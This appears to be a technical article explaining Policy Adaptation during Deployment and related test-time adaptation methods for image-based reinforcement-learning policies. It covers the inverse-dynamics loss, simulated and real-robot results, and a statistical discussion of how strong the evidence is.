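# Self-supervised test-time adaptation of visual reinforcement-learning policies

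## The problem of changed images and no reward

Self-supervised test-time adaptation is a family of methods for robots and simulated agents that act from camera images. The agent's policy is a neural network that turns each image into an action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a reward function scores the outcomes, and training adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that score higher. After training, the policy often has to work where the background, lighting or camera position is different and there is no reward function. These methods keep updating the weights in the new conditions, using only the incoming images and the agent's own actions. The best-known early method, Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), dates from 2020.

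Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) tested PAD on a real robot in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*. They trained a policy in simulation to push a yellow cube onto a red disc, then ran it on a Kinova Gen3 arm using only images from an uncalibrated camera. The baseline for every comparison was the frozen policy, which received no further updates after training. It succeeded in 22 of 25 runs (88%) on a table that roughly resembled the simulation, but in only 15 of 25 (60%) over a patterned tablecloth and 15 of 25 under moving disco lights. These figures are coarse because there were so few runs, but the drop is large. The tablecloth also raised the friction under the cube, so the disco lights are the cleaner example of a task that stayed the same while its images changed.

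### From state to image to action

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P* that gives the next state from the current state and action, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the pushing task, the state is the position of the arm, the cube and the disc. The policy receives only an observation *o*, the image. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γ^t *R*(*s_t*, *a_t*). To score a policy, researchers usually report its return, the undiscounted sum of the rewards in one episode.

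*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines the deployment problem using two environments that share the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, and differ only in how a state becomes an image. The agent receives images and rewards during training, but at test time it receives different images and no rewards. This change in images is called a visual shift. The correct action in each state stays the same, so a policy that could infer the state from the new images would not need to learn new behavior.

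Splitting the policy into two parts helps show where the failure occurs. The encoder π_e turns the image into features, and the policy head π_a turns the features into an action, so that π(*o*) = π_a(π_e(*o*)). In the simulated control tasks of Hansen and colleagues, the input is a stack of three colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, which the encoder's eight convolutional layers reduce to 32 feature maps of 21 × 21 values. Where to split the policy is a design choice. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) puts eleven convolutional layers in the encoder. Most adaptation methods update the encoder but not the head, so the split determines which weights can change.

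Yang, Ze and Xu (2023), in *MoVie*, explain the failure in terms of the encoder and the head. During training, the encoder learned to map images in a set *O* to features in a set *Z*, and the head learned to map *Z* to actions. Images from the test environment belong to a different set, *O*′, which the encoder maps to features *Z*′ that the head was not trained on. The head still outputs an action, with no sign that anything is wrong. When Yoneda and colleagues moved a simulated reaching policy to a real UR-5 arm, the frozen policy repeatedly drove the gripper to the edge of the table, wherever the target was, and succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes.

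The features can also depend on the wrong parts of the image. Hansen and Wang found that their baseline policies tended to rely on details such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in the training environment but be absent elsewhere.

The natural fix is to change the encoder so that it maps *O*′ back to *Z*. The head, which holds the part of the skill that required reward to learn, can then stay unchanged.

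### Appearance, camera and physics

Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, model a visual shift as a function that turns each clean image into a cluttered one. They assume that this function is injective, meaning that two different clean images never become the same cluttered image, so the cluttered images still contain everything the policy needs. This strong assumption is less plausible in one of their own tests, which randomly masks a quarter of each image and so removes whatever the mask covers.

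Changes of appearance affect colours, textures, lighting and background but leave objects in place, whereas a change of camera position moves almost everything in the image. Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases: a camera at a new fixed position, a camera that travels around the scene, a camera that shakes, and a lens with a different field of view. They argue that recolouring and blending training images, which helps with changes of appearance, works less well for changes of view, and that rendering every possible view during training takes too much computation. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), policies trained by imitation with randomised camera positions still all did worse from elevated and oblique angles outside the training range.

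A change in physical dynamics is different because it alters *P* itself, and the best action in a given state may change with it. An update that perfectly restored the old features would restore the old actions, which may now be wrong. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) covers a case where only the dynamics change, in which a Unitree Go2 robot dog adapts as it walks with weight plates on one calf. Real deployments tend to mix types of change, as the tablecloth did, so Hansen and colleagues isolated the physics in a simulated version of the pushing task. When they changed the object's mass, size and friction, the arm's mounting and the gripper's speed together, the frozen policy succeeded in 56% of 50 configurations.

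### What remains without reward

The obvious remedy is to continue reinforcement learning in the test environment, but this requires a reward. In simulation the reward is easy to compute because the simulator keeps an exact record of the state. Hansen and Wang's simulated pushing task, for example, gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the cube is at the goal and a small penalty proportional to the cube's distance from the goal. Computing the same reward on a real table requires measuring the cube's position, either with extra sensors or with a vision system that can itself cope with changes such as a new tablecloth.

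Reward would also be slow to help. Hansen and colleagues gathered episodes with rewards in simulated scenes with random colours and fine-tuned a trained policy on them. On a task in which a two-legged figure has to walk, the frozen policy had a return of 406. The return was 395 after fine-tuning on one episode, 489 after ten, and 561 after a hundred. A single episode made the policy worse on all three tasks they tried.

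Some recent work instead builds a reward signal at deployment. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for vision-language-action policies, which are large robot policies that map images and a written instruction to actions.

Even without a reward, each time step yields a transition consisting of an observation, the action that the policy took, and the next observation. A self-supervised loss hides part of this transition and trains a network to predict it from the rest. For example, an inverse dynamics model predicts the action from the features of the images before and after it. PAD uses this loss for motor control. Some methods also use material from training, such as stored features or a frozen model of how features change over time. Each method uses the auxiliary gradient, which is the gradient of the self-supervised loss with respect to the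 encoder's weights. The loss does not refer to the cube or the disc, so the approach works only if steps that lower the loss also happen to move the features towards values that the head can use.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network with a shared feature extractor and two branches. One branch classified the object in the image. The other predicted whether the image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no human labelling. At test time, they updated the shared layers on the rotation task using a single test image, then classified that image. The standard version took ten gradient steps per image and then discarded the updates, while an online version took one step per image and kept it. On small photographs with 15 kinds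 of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, the online version often cut the error by more than ten percentage points compared with the same network without updates, and never raised it by more than 0.2 points. They also proved, for a simplified convex model, that the update helps when the gradients of the two tasks are correlated.

Three of those researchers, Yu Sun, Xiaolong Wang and Alexei Efros, then worked with Hansen on PAD. Control adds a difficulty because a policy's actions, unlike a classifier's predictions, help determine the next image. A bad update can therefore spoil the data for the update after it.

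### Three protocols

Published results depend heavily on how much experience of the test environment a method gets before anyone scores it.

The strictest protocol allows adaptation only within one episode. Hansen and colleagues start from the trained weights, with no prior training in the new scene, and make one update per time step using the latest observation until the episode ends. The return includes the early steps, when the encoder has hardly changed.

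Other researchers let the policy adapt over many episodes in one kind of changed scene. Yang and colleagues allow 20 episodes, keep up to 256 past observations in memory, and make 32 updates per time step. Zhou and colleagues allow 100,000 steps in most settings and 400,000 for the hardest video backgrounds, or about 100 to 400 episodes at 1,000 steps each, and report results from the last episode.

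Some methods collect the data before the task starts. Yoneda and colleagues gather transitions in the test environment with random actions, adapt the encoder on them, and then run the task. They were surprised that random actions sufficed, since some states are reachable only by a competent policy. *Juno* (2026) also collects its data first, to adapt a vision-language-action policy. The trained policy makes 40 attempts on a real arm in each changed condition, is adapted offline, and is then evaluated with its weights fixed. Under changing light, its success rate rose from 55% to 70%.

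A robot that must work immediately can use only the single-episode protocol, and comparisons across protocols easily mislead. Zhou and colleagues state that the adaptation methods in their comparison had at least 100,000 steps. Yet on four tasks with strong colour changes, their PAD scores and standard deviations are identical to those Hansen and colleagues published in 2020 for adaptation within one episode. The older numbers seem to have been copied into the table. The default version of Zhou and colleagues' method also uses rewards from the test environment when they are available. The gap between PAD and Zhou and colleagues' method on those tasks is therefore probably not due to the methods alone.

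### The test beds

Most of the simulated evidence comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which simple bodies are controlled with continuous actions. For example, a two-legged walker has to stand or walk, a cart has to swing up a pole, and a cup has to catch a ball on a string. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and a return near 1,000 is close to perfect. The camera, light and background never change in the original suite, so researchers have added those changes themselves.

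Hansen and Wang introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), which builds on the colour and video tests from the PAD paper. For each of five tasks, the policy trains in one fixed scene and is then tested on four sets of scenes. Two sets randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the body, either mildly (color_easy) or strongly (color_hard). The other two insert natural video, either in the sky alone (video_easy) or in place of the whole background (video_hard). On the walking task, the return of a frozen policy trained with random cropping of its images fell from 606 with video in the sky to 56 with the whole background replaced. The benchmark is still in use, for instance in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026).

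The Distracting Control Suite adds camera changes and a scale of difficulty. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, vary the background, the colours and the camera pose on six tasks and leave the physics untouched. Each change has an intensity from 0 to 1 and can either stay constant during an episode or vary smoothly. They trained policies in the clean suite and looked for the intensity at which the best ones lost half their score:

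| Type of change | Intensity at which half the score is gone | What that intensity means |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | each colour channel shifts by up to 0.6 of its range |
| Camera pose | 0.2 | angles of up to 18 degrees, distance 0.9 to 1.3 times the original |
| Background | below 0.1 | the new background blended in at less than 10% |

Combined changes lower performance more than their separate effects would predict. One of the stronger methods, trained and tested with mild moving distractions, kept 80% of its clean score under camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background changes. Multiplying these gives 68%, but the method kept 42% when all three changes were applied at once.

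Yoneda and colleagues use a modified version of this suite. They apply one type of distraction at a time, sample it once at the start and keep it fixed throughout adaptation, and redefine intensity as distance from the training scene. Their scores at intensity 1.0 are therefore not comparable with those of Stone and colleagues.

Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues built CRLMaze, a navigation task in the video game Doom, to study agents that keep learning from reward while a maze's lights, textures and objects change (*Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, 2019). The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earns 100 points for each column it picks up and loses 200 for each lantern it touches. Hansen and colleagues trained agents in a single version of the maze, then removed the reward and tested them with new lighting or with new textures on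 the walls, floor or ceiling. The plain frozen policy scored 371 in the training maze, −30 under new lighting and −380 with new walls, compared with about −870 for random actions. Standard errors over ten training runs range from 145 to 213 points, so small score differences on CRLMaze are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

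## How the inverse-dynamics update works

PAD adds a second head alongside the policy head. This new head takes the same features from the encoder and predicts the action the agent has just taken. The network is therefore Y-shaped, like the image classifier of Sun and colleagues. The encoder π_e has weights θ_e, the policy head π_a has weights θ_a, and the self-supervised head π_s has weights θ_s. After deployment, PAD keeps updating θ_e and θ_s but leaves θ_a fixed.

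### Two heads on one encoder

Hansen and colleagues first train all three groups together in the training environment, where reward is still available. They minimise

J(θ_a, θ_e) + α L(θ_s, θ_e)

where J is the reinforcement-learning objective, written as a loss so that a lower value means more expected reward. L is the self-supervised loss, and the number α sets how much it counts. The policy head learns only from J and the self-supervised head only from L. The encoder learns from both, so its features have to serve both heads.

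For two consecutive observations *o_t* and *o_t+1*, with the action *a_t* between them, the inverse dynamics loss is

L = ℓ( *a_t*, π_s( π_e(*o_t*), π_e(*o_t+1*) ) )

For continuous actions, such as the movement of a gripper, ℓ is the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions. For discrete actions, the head outputs a probability for each possible action, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the agent took. In a maze with three actions, a head that gives each action equal probability has a loss of log 3, or about 1.1, and a perfect head has a loss of zero.

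Before PAD, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used the same loss in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* to learn features for an agent that explores a video game and is rewarded for reaching situations it predicts badly. They wanted features that cover whatever the agent controls or is affected by, and that leave out the rest, such as leaves moving in a breeze. Encoding the leaves does not help a network predict the agent's action, so a network trained only on that task has no need to encode them. The same property is attractive for visual shifts, since a new tablecloth does not help predict which way the arm moved.

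PAD's inverse-dynamics loss gives the encoder no incentive to encode a distractor that doesn't help predict the action, but it gives an incentive to remove one only where the distractor disturbs that prediction. A forward dynamics loss can add a further incentive. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) used both losses to train an encoder on images of two dots, one that the actions moved and one that moved at random. The encoder ignored the random dot, which they explain by the combination of the two losses. Encoding that dot would make the next features harder to predict without making the action any easier to predict.

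### Why the joint training comes first

Attaching a new self-supervised head to a trained policy is not enough to start adapting, because the head's weights are random. Its early errors would reflect those weights more than any fault in the encoder's features, so the updates would change the encoder to suit an untrained head.

Training the new head on a finished, fixed encoder would solve that problem, but the encoder would have learned from reward alone, with nothing to make its features suitable for predicting actions. An update that improved the prediction could easily change something the policy head depends on. Hansen and colleagues conjecture that joint training keeps an encoder update for one task from spoiling the other. In a 2021 blog post, they state the assumption that the gradients of the two tasks must be sufficiently correlated, which is also the condition in Sun and colleagues'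 proof. Joint training makes this correlation more plausible in the training environment but cannot guarantee it for images the encoder has never processed.

Joint training can also change the policy before any adaptation. In Sun and colleagues' image-recognition work, adding the rotation task during training lowered the error on uncorrupted photographs from 8.9% to 8.1%, with no updates at test time. A fair test of adaptation therefore compares PAD with a frozen policy that has the same jointly trained weights.

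### One step at deployment

In the test environment there is no J, and the agent minimises L alone. At each time step it observes the result of its last action, updates the encoder once, and uses the updated encoder to choose the next action:

```
load θe, θa, θs from joint training
o_prev = first observation
a_prev = πa(πe(centre_crop(o_prev)))

repeat until the episode ends:
    carry out a_prev and observe o
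    X  = 32 random crops of o_prev
    Y  = 32 random crops of o          # drawn separately from X
    L  = mean error of πs(πe(X), πe(Y)) against a_prev
    take one gradient step on θe and θs to lower L
    a_prev = πa(πe(centre_crop(o)))    # θa never changes
    o_prev = o
```

The first action of an episode is the one the frozen policy would take, because the agent has no transition to learn from yet. After that, each action comes from a slightly different encoder, and the changes accumulate. The agent keeps the previous observation and action only long enough to form one transition, then discards them.

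A single transition is very little data for a gradient step, so the agent makes 32 versions of it by cropping. The camera image is 100 pixels wide and the network takes 84, so the crop has 17 possible positions in each direction. The two observations get different crops, so the whole scene can shift by up to 16 pixels between them regardless of the action. The inverse-dynamics head therefore cannot rely on how far the arm moved across the image, and has to use relations within each view, such as the angle of a joint. When the agent acts, it uses the centre crop, so the policy head always receives the same framing.

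The 32 pairs all show the same moment, which rules out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using averages over the batch. Those averages are inaccurate when every item is nearly the same. Sun and colleagues had the same problem because their batches also contained only altered copies of one image, so they used normalisation that does not depend on the batch.

The update also takes much more computation than running a frozen policy, which encodes one observation per time step. PAD encodes 64 more and computes gradients through all of them before the agent can act.

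The main settings for the simulated control tasks are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Observation | 3 stacked colour frames, cropped from 100 × 100 to 84 × 84 pixels |
| Shared encoder | 8 convolutional layers |
| Features | 32 maps of 21 × 21, or 14,112 values |
| Each head | 4 fully connected layers according to the paper's main text, 3 according to its appendix |
| Batch at deployment | 32 random crops of the latest transition |
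| Updates | 1 per time step |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 on most tasks |

Hansen and colleagues write the update as the old weights minus the gradient, leaving out the learning rate. But they use the Adam optimiser, which divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its recent size, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and only loosely on how large the loss is. The update can therefore move the encoder by a noticeable amount even when the scene has hardly changed and L is already low. Sun and colleagues used plain gradient descent without momentum, where a smaller gradient produces a smaller step.

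### How a better action prediction can repair the policy

A one-dimensional example shows why this might work. Suppose a cart stands at position *x* on a line, and an action *a* moves it to *x* + *a*. In the training environment, the image is the number *x*. The encoder multiplies it by a weight *w*, which training has set to 1, so the feature *z* equals the position. The policy head outputs −*z*, which brings the cart to zero in one move. The self-supervised head subtracts the feature before the move from the feature after it, which gives *a* exactly, so the loss is zero.

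Now let the camera change so that the image is *x*/2. The feature is half what it should be, and the cart covers only half the distance to its target. The predicted action is also too small, at *wa*/2, so the loss is

L = *a*² (*w*/2 − 1)²

and gradient descent on *w* raises it from 1 towards 2. At 2 the feature equals the position again, and the policy head, which has not changed, sends the cart to the right place. No reward was necessary. The factor *a*² also means that a cart standing still learns nothing.

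If the new image is instead *x* + 3, both features are too large by 3 and the error cancels in the subtraction. The predicted action is still correct, so the loss and its gradient stay at zero and the cart goes to −3 every time. An inverse dynamics loss measures errors in how the features change when the agent acts, so errors that are the same before and after the action can leave it unchanged. Such errors rarely cancel exactly in a deep network, but a low loss still doesn't prove that the policy head is getting the right input.

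Bodnar, Hausman and colleagues (2020), in *A Geometric Perspective on Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation*, checked whether something like the first case happens in a real network. They ran episodes with the same starting state and actions in the training and test environments, so that each pair of images showed the same state in different colours. On a reaching task and a finger-spinning task, in which a finger spins an object, adaptation reduced the angle between the features of the paired images, although the loss never compares the two environments. The features of the original training images also drifted away from their old values.

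The result depends on how and where the distance between paired features is measured. The straight-line distance grew at the encoder's output for most of the adaptation and shrank only deeper in the network, in a narrow layer of 100 units inside the policy head. The update seems to have reduced the differences that the policy head responds to, which is enough for control, even though it did not restore the encoder's original output.

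### Fixing the self-supervised head

PAD updates the self-supervised head along with the encoder, which could be a weakness because the head can lower the loss by adapting to the wrong features, without improving the policy. In the cart example, suppose the head multiplies its output by a weight *v* that also starts at 1. If *v* and the encoder's weight *w* learn at the same rate from images of *x*/2, they rise together until *v* × *w* = 2, when each is about 1.41. The action prediction is then perfect, but the feature is only 0.71 of the true position. If *v* were fixed at 1, the encoder would have to make the whole correction.

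Hansen and colleagues tested updating only the encoder on three control tasks, keeping the self-supervised head at its trained values. On the walking task, the return was 406 without adaptation, 452 with the head fixed and 468 with both parts updated. Updating the encoder alone therefore accounts for 46 of the 62 points gained. Updating the head as well did no visible harm, but the remaining 16-point difference is too small to show that it helped.

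Sun and colleagues had also found a negligible difference in image recognition. They explain that when an update consists of one gradient step, the encoder's gradient is the same whether or not the head is updated too, because both gradients are computed from the same starting weights. In PAD, this is strictly true only of the first update in an episode. By the second, the head has changed, and the encoder's gradient is computed through the changed head. With a small learning rate, the two procedures probably give similar results for a while.

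### Why PAD predicts actions and not the next features

A forward dynamics model is an obvious alternative. It takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, with the loss

L_fwd = ‖ *g*(π_e(*o_t*), *a_t*) − π_e(*o_t+1*) ‖²

However, the encoder produces both the input and the target. If it outputs the same vector for every image, and *g* learns to output that vector too, the loss is zero. *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), a study of robots that learn how objects move by prodding them, had already warned of this solution, and Hansen and colleagues give it as their reason for predicting actions. In a deployed policy, the policy head would get the same features whatever the camera showed, so the agent would keep repeating one action.

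Predicting the action removes this easy solution because the target is something the agent did, which the encoder cannot alter. Ivashkov and colleagues calculate the loss for a constant encoder. The self-supervised head would get the same input every time, so under squared error it could do no better than predict the average action. Its expected loss would be E‖*a* − E[*a*]‖², the variance of the actions. A lower loss requires features that still contain information about what happened.

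They also trained encoders from scratch on recorded data from four simulated tasks, using the forward loss either alone or with the inverse loss added. The encoders trained on the forward loss alone seldom collapsed completely, but they lost a lot of information. On a block-pushing task, a linear readout of their features explained 29% of the variance in the pusher's position, compared with 99% when the inverse loss was added. Planning with the forward-only features was far worse on all four tasks. PAD starts from a trained encoder and takes small steps, so a forward loss would presumably take longer to do the same damage.

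The argument is weaker for PAD's own updates, because the formula takes the variance over a varied set of actions, whereas each PAD batch contains 32 copies of a single action and so has zero variance. Within one update, the self-supervised head could lower the loss just by shifting its output towards that action, whatever the features were. The next transition usually has a different action, which limits this shift, so an agent that repeats one action for a long time has less protection. Bodnar and colleagues found that updating on only the latest transition degraded the policy over many episodes, and that drawing from a store of past transitions worked better. They attribute the damage to forgetting, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of the single action.

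Inverse dynamics has limits even with plenty of data. Ivashkov and colleagues assume that the action can be recovered from consecutive observations, which fails when two actions have the same visible effect, as when an arm presses against a wall with more or less force. Features trained with the inverse loss can also leave out information that matters to the task. In their block-pushing experiment, a linear readout explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation from these features, compared with 93% from features trained with a different safeguard against collapse. This may also happen when the task is to push a cube onto a disc, because the gripper's movement reveals the action whether or not the features represent the disc. J made the encoder keep track of the disc during training, but nothing does so directly at deployment.

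Because a trained policy chooses the action from the first observation, the self-supervised head may also be able to predict the action from that observation alone, without using the next one. It would then be learning to imitate the policy, including its mistakes. Ivashkov and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a biased policy makes an irrelevant part of the scene correlate with the actions and the encoder learns to keep it.

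Forward prediction is still usable if something prevents the constant solution, which requires the encoder and the forward model to change together. Later methods for visual shifts do this by freezing the forward model. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) instead freezes the encoder and updates only the forward model, so the targets cannot drift. This suits its goal of adapting to changed physics, but a frozen encoder cannot correct features that a new background has altered.

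### Rotation prediction

PAD can also run with a different self-supervised loss. Hansen and colleagues use rotation prediction as well, which they take from *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018). Sun and colleagues used the same task on photographs, while PAD rotates the agent's latest observation. The loss is the cross-entropy over the four possible angles, so assigning the angles equal probability gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. The joint training and the rest of the deployment loop stay the same.

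Rotation prediction needs neither the previous observation nor the action, so the agent can make its first update before it moves. For the same reason, the loss contains no information about how the agent's actions change the scene. To recognise the rotation, the encoder has to represent whatever shows which way is up, such as the floor of a room or the posture of a body. Sun and colleagues saw the effect of this in video frames, where adapting by rotation prediction improved recognition of dogs and ships but made no difference for aeroplanes, for which they consider the task less meaningful.

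## Results of policy adaptation during deployment

Hansen and colleagues compared four policies to separate the effect of joint training from that of the updates at deployment. The plain policy learned from reward alone, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The randomized policy learned in the same way but with domain randomization, here varying the scene's colours during training. The jointly trained policy also had the inverse-dynamics head, but stayed frozen after training. PAD started from the jointly trained weights and kept updating them. Comparing the jointly trained policy with the plain one therefore measures the effect of joint training, and comparing it with PAD measures the effect of adaptation.

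Hansen and colleagues report that adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 environments, including the CRLMaze tests. Small gains count as much as large ones in this total. For example, on one finger-turning task with video backgrounds, the return rose from 355 to 362, with a standard deviation of about 100 between training runs.

### Simulated control

The largest set of results comes from the DeepMind Control Suite. Hansen and colleagues trained each policy with ten random seeds and ran each one from 100 random starting states. They tested nine tasks with random colours, eight with video backgrounds and five with distracting objects. On most tasks the agent repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps allows about 250 updates.

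With random colours, the mean returns and standard deviations between seeds were:

| Task | Plain | Randomized | Jointly trained, frozen | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 414 ± 74 | 594 ± 104 | 406 ± 29 | 468 ± 47 |
| Stand | 719 ± 74 | 715 ± 96 | 743 ± 37 | 797 ± 46 |
| Swing up a pole | 592 ± 50 | 647 ± 48 | 585 ± 73 | 630 ± 63 |
| Balance a pole | 857 ± 60 | 867 ± 37 | 835 ± 40 | 848 ± 29 |
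| Catch a ball in a cup | 411 ± 183 | 470 ± 252 | 471 ± 75 | 563 ± 50 |
| Spin an object | 626 ± 163 | 465 ± 314 | 757 ± 62 | 803 ± 72 |
| Turn an object | 270 ± 43 | 167 ± 26 | 283 ± 51 | 304 ± 46 |
| Run | 154 ± 41 | 145 ± 29 | 121 ± 38 | 159 ± 28 |
| Reach a target | 163 ± 45 | 105 ± 37 | 201 ± 32 | 214 ± 44 |

Adaptation raised the mean on all nine tasks, with gains ranging from 13 points on balancing and reaching to 92 on catching. With ten seeds, the standard error of each mean is about a third of the standard deviation in the table. Assuming the two columns are independent, the gain is more than twice its standard error on four tasks (walking, standing, catching and running). The 13-point gain on balancing has a standard error of about 16 points.

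This calculation is probably too cautious, because PAD and the jointly trained policy share the same ten sets of starting weights. The difference within each seed would be a better measure, and it may vary less than the scores do. The consistent direction of the results is also evidence, because if the updates made no difference, the chance of nine gains out of nine would be 1 in 512.

PAD did not improve on the plain policy in the balancing task. Joint training lowered the return from 857 to 835, and adaptation recovered a little over half of the loss. On running, too, adaptation mostly made up for a loss from joint training. Comparing PAD only with the jointly trained policy would hide these losses.

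The policy trained with domain randomization beat PAD on walking and on both pole tasks, and PAD did better on the other six. The test favoured this policy, because domain randomization had prepared it for random colours. Even so, it did worse than the plain policy on both finger tasks that involved moving an object.

The balance between joint training and adaptation depends on the kind of visual shift, as the averages over tasks show:

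| Test | Tasks | Plain | Jointly trained, frozen | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 9 | 467 | 489 | 532 |
| Video backgrounds | 8 | 497 | 533 | 569 |
| Distracting objects | 5 | 583 | 677 | 698 |

With random colours, adaptation accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. With video backgrounds, adaptation and joint training contribute about equally. With distracting objects, joint training accounts for 94 of the 115 points gained, mostly because it raised the catching score from 177 to 482 and the spinning score from 652 to 836 before any update. Adaptation slightly lowered the scores on both pole tasks in that test, from 776 to 771 for swinging up and from 964 to 960 for balancing. The frozen policy's balancing score was already close to perfect, so it had little room to improve.

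The gains are also small compared with the loss caused by the visual shift. On the walking task, the jointly trained policy had a return of 911 in its training environment and 406 with random colours. PAD raised the return with random colours to 468, recovering about an eighth of the loss.

### Keeping the updates

Hansen and colleagues also tested a variant that restores the trained weights before each update, so that updates do not accumulate. Averaged over the nine tasks with random colours, the return was 489 without adaptation, 497 with resetting and 532 when the updates accumulated. A single transition evidently contains too little information to correct the encoder in one update. Resetting gave a higher return than accumulation on two tasks, turning an object (321 against 304) and reaching (241 against 214), though these differences are small compared with the spread between seeds.

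If the benefit accumulates, it should be larger in longer episodes, where the early steps with a nearly unchanged encoder matter less. On walking, PAD's gain over the jointly trained policy grew from 15% at the normal length to 44% in episodes ten times as long, where the return rose from 3,830 to 5,505. In these longer episodes, PAD also raised the return on standing from 7,832 to 8,566, but slightly lowered it on balancing, from 7,746 to 7,670.

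Adaptation has performed much worse over longer runs. Bodnar and colleagues applied PAD's online update for 50,000 transitions, about twenty times as many updates as in one of the long walking episodes, and drew new colours for every episode. The return was lower than the unadapted policy's on all six tasks. It was 332 on walking, compared with 612 without adaptation, and 94 on swinging up a pole, compared with 555. When the updates instead used a store of past transitions, the return reached 657 on walking, but on the pole task it was 491, still lower than without adaptation.

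The two experiments are compatible because one used a single long episode, while the other carried its updates through many differently coloured scenes. Their designs do not show whether the number of updates or the changing scenes harmed performance more. The outcome also depended on the learning algorithm. QT-Opt has no separate policy head and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. With this algorithm, online updates raised the return on four of six tasks under new backgrounds but lowered it on all six under new colours.

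A deployed agent may also be adapting when nothing has changed. In the original training environment, adapting with PAD lowered the return on walking slightly, from 911 to 895, which was still above the plain policy's 847. Joint training had made the policy better at its original task, which probably also explains part of its advantage in changed scenes.

### Compared with learning from reward

Hansen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of how much rewarded training the self-supervised updates can replace. On the walking task, PAD adapted without reward during the scored episode and reached a return of 468. Fine-tuning with reward reached 395 after one episode and 489 after ten.

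The comparison favours PAD in one respect, because PAD adapts to the scene where it is scored, while the rewarded episodes came from randomly coloured scenes. The comparison is also weak evidence about longer deployments. Training with reward kept improving the policy over a hundred episodes, whereas Bodnar and colleagues' results suggest that PAD's online updates may not keep doing so.

### The real arm

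On the Kinova arm, Hansen and colleagues tested reaching as well as pushing. Each policy made 25 runs per setting, spread over five goal positions:

| Task and setting | Plain | Randomized | Jointly trained, frozen | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, ordinary table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, tablecloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, ordinary table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
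| Push, tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

Adaptation accounted for almost all of the improvement in pushing with the tablecloth. Joint training added one success in 25 runs, and adaptation added six more. For pushing under disco lights, joint training and adaptation each added three successes. For reaching under disco lights, joint training added four and adaptation only one. With the tablecloth, domain randomization did as well as PAD at reaching but worse at pushing.

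How much can 25 runs establish? For pushing over the tablecloth, the jointly trained policy succeeded 16 times and PAD 22 times. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 25 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 25) ≈ 0.116

or about 12 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the gain of 24 points therefore runs from 1 to 47. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Under disco lights, the gain of 12 points has an interval from −11 to 35, which is compatible with no benefit or even some harm.

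Pooling the runs from all six settings gives a clearer result, with the jointly trained policy succeeding in 118 of 150 runs and PAD in 136, a difference of 12 percentage points with an interval of about 4 to 20. The interval assumes the runs are independent, but they share five goal positions, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger. The robot results make an average benefit from adaptation likely, but they don't establish its size under any one change.

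### Changed physics

PAD's strongest robot result comes from the simulated pushing test in which the object, the mounting and the gripper all changed together. Over the 50 configurations, the success rate was 56% for the plain policy, 48% for the jointly trained policy without adaptation, and 76% with adaptation. The adapted policy's rate was 28 points higher than without adaptation (95% interval about 10 to 46) and 20 points higher than the plain policy's (95% interval about 2 to 38).

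Changing only the mounting gave the opposite pattern. Joint training raised success from 68% to 86%, and success was 84% after adaptation. So a large gain over the plain policy doesn't by itself show that the adaptation updates helped.

That PAD helped when the physics changed is somewhat surprising, since restoring the old features would also restore the old actions. In their blog post, Hansen and colleagues point out that an inverse dynamics model connects observations directly to actions, so its error can also reflect a change such as higher friction. This explains why there is a signal to learn from, but neither it nor the success rates alone can explain why the fixed policy head should turn the resulting features into better actions.

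### Tests by other researchers

Many later papers include PAD in their tables, but the scores are often copied from the original paper. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same means and standard deviations as the PAD paper for the DeepMind Control tasks, so its PAD scores on those tasks are not a replication.

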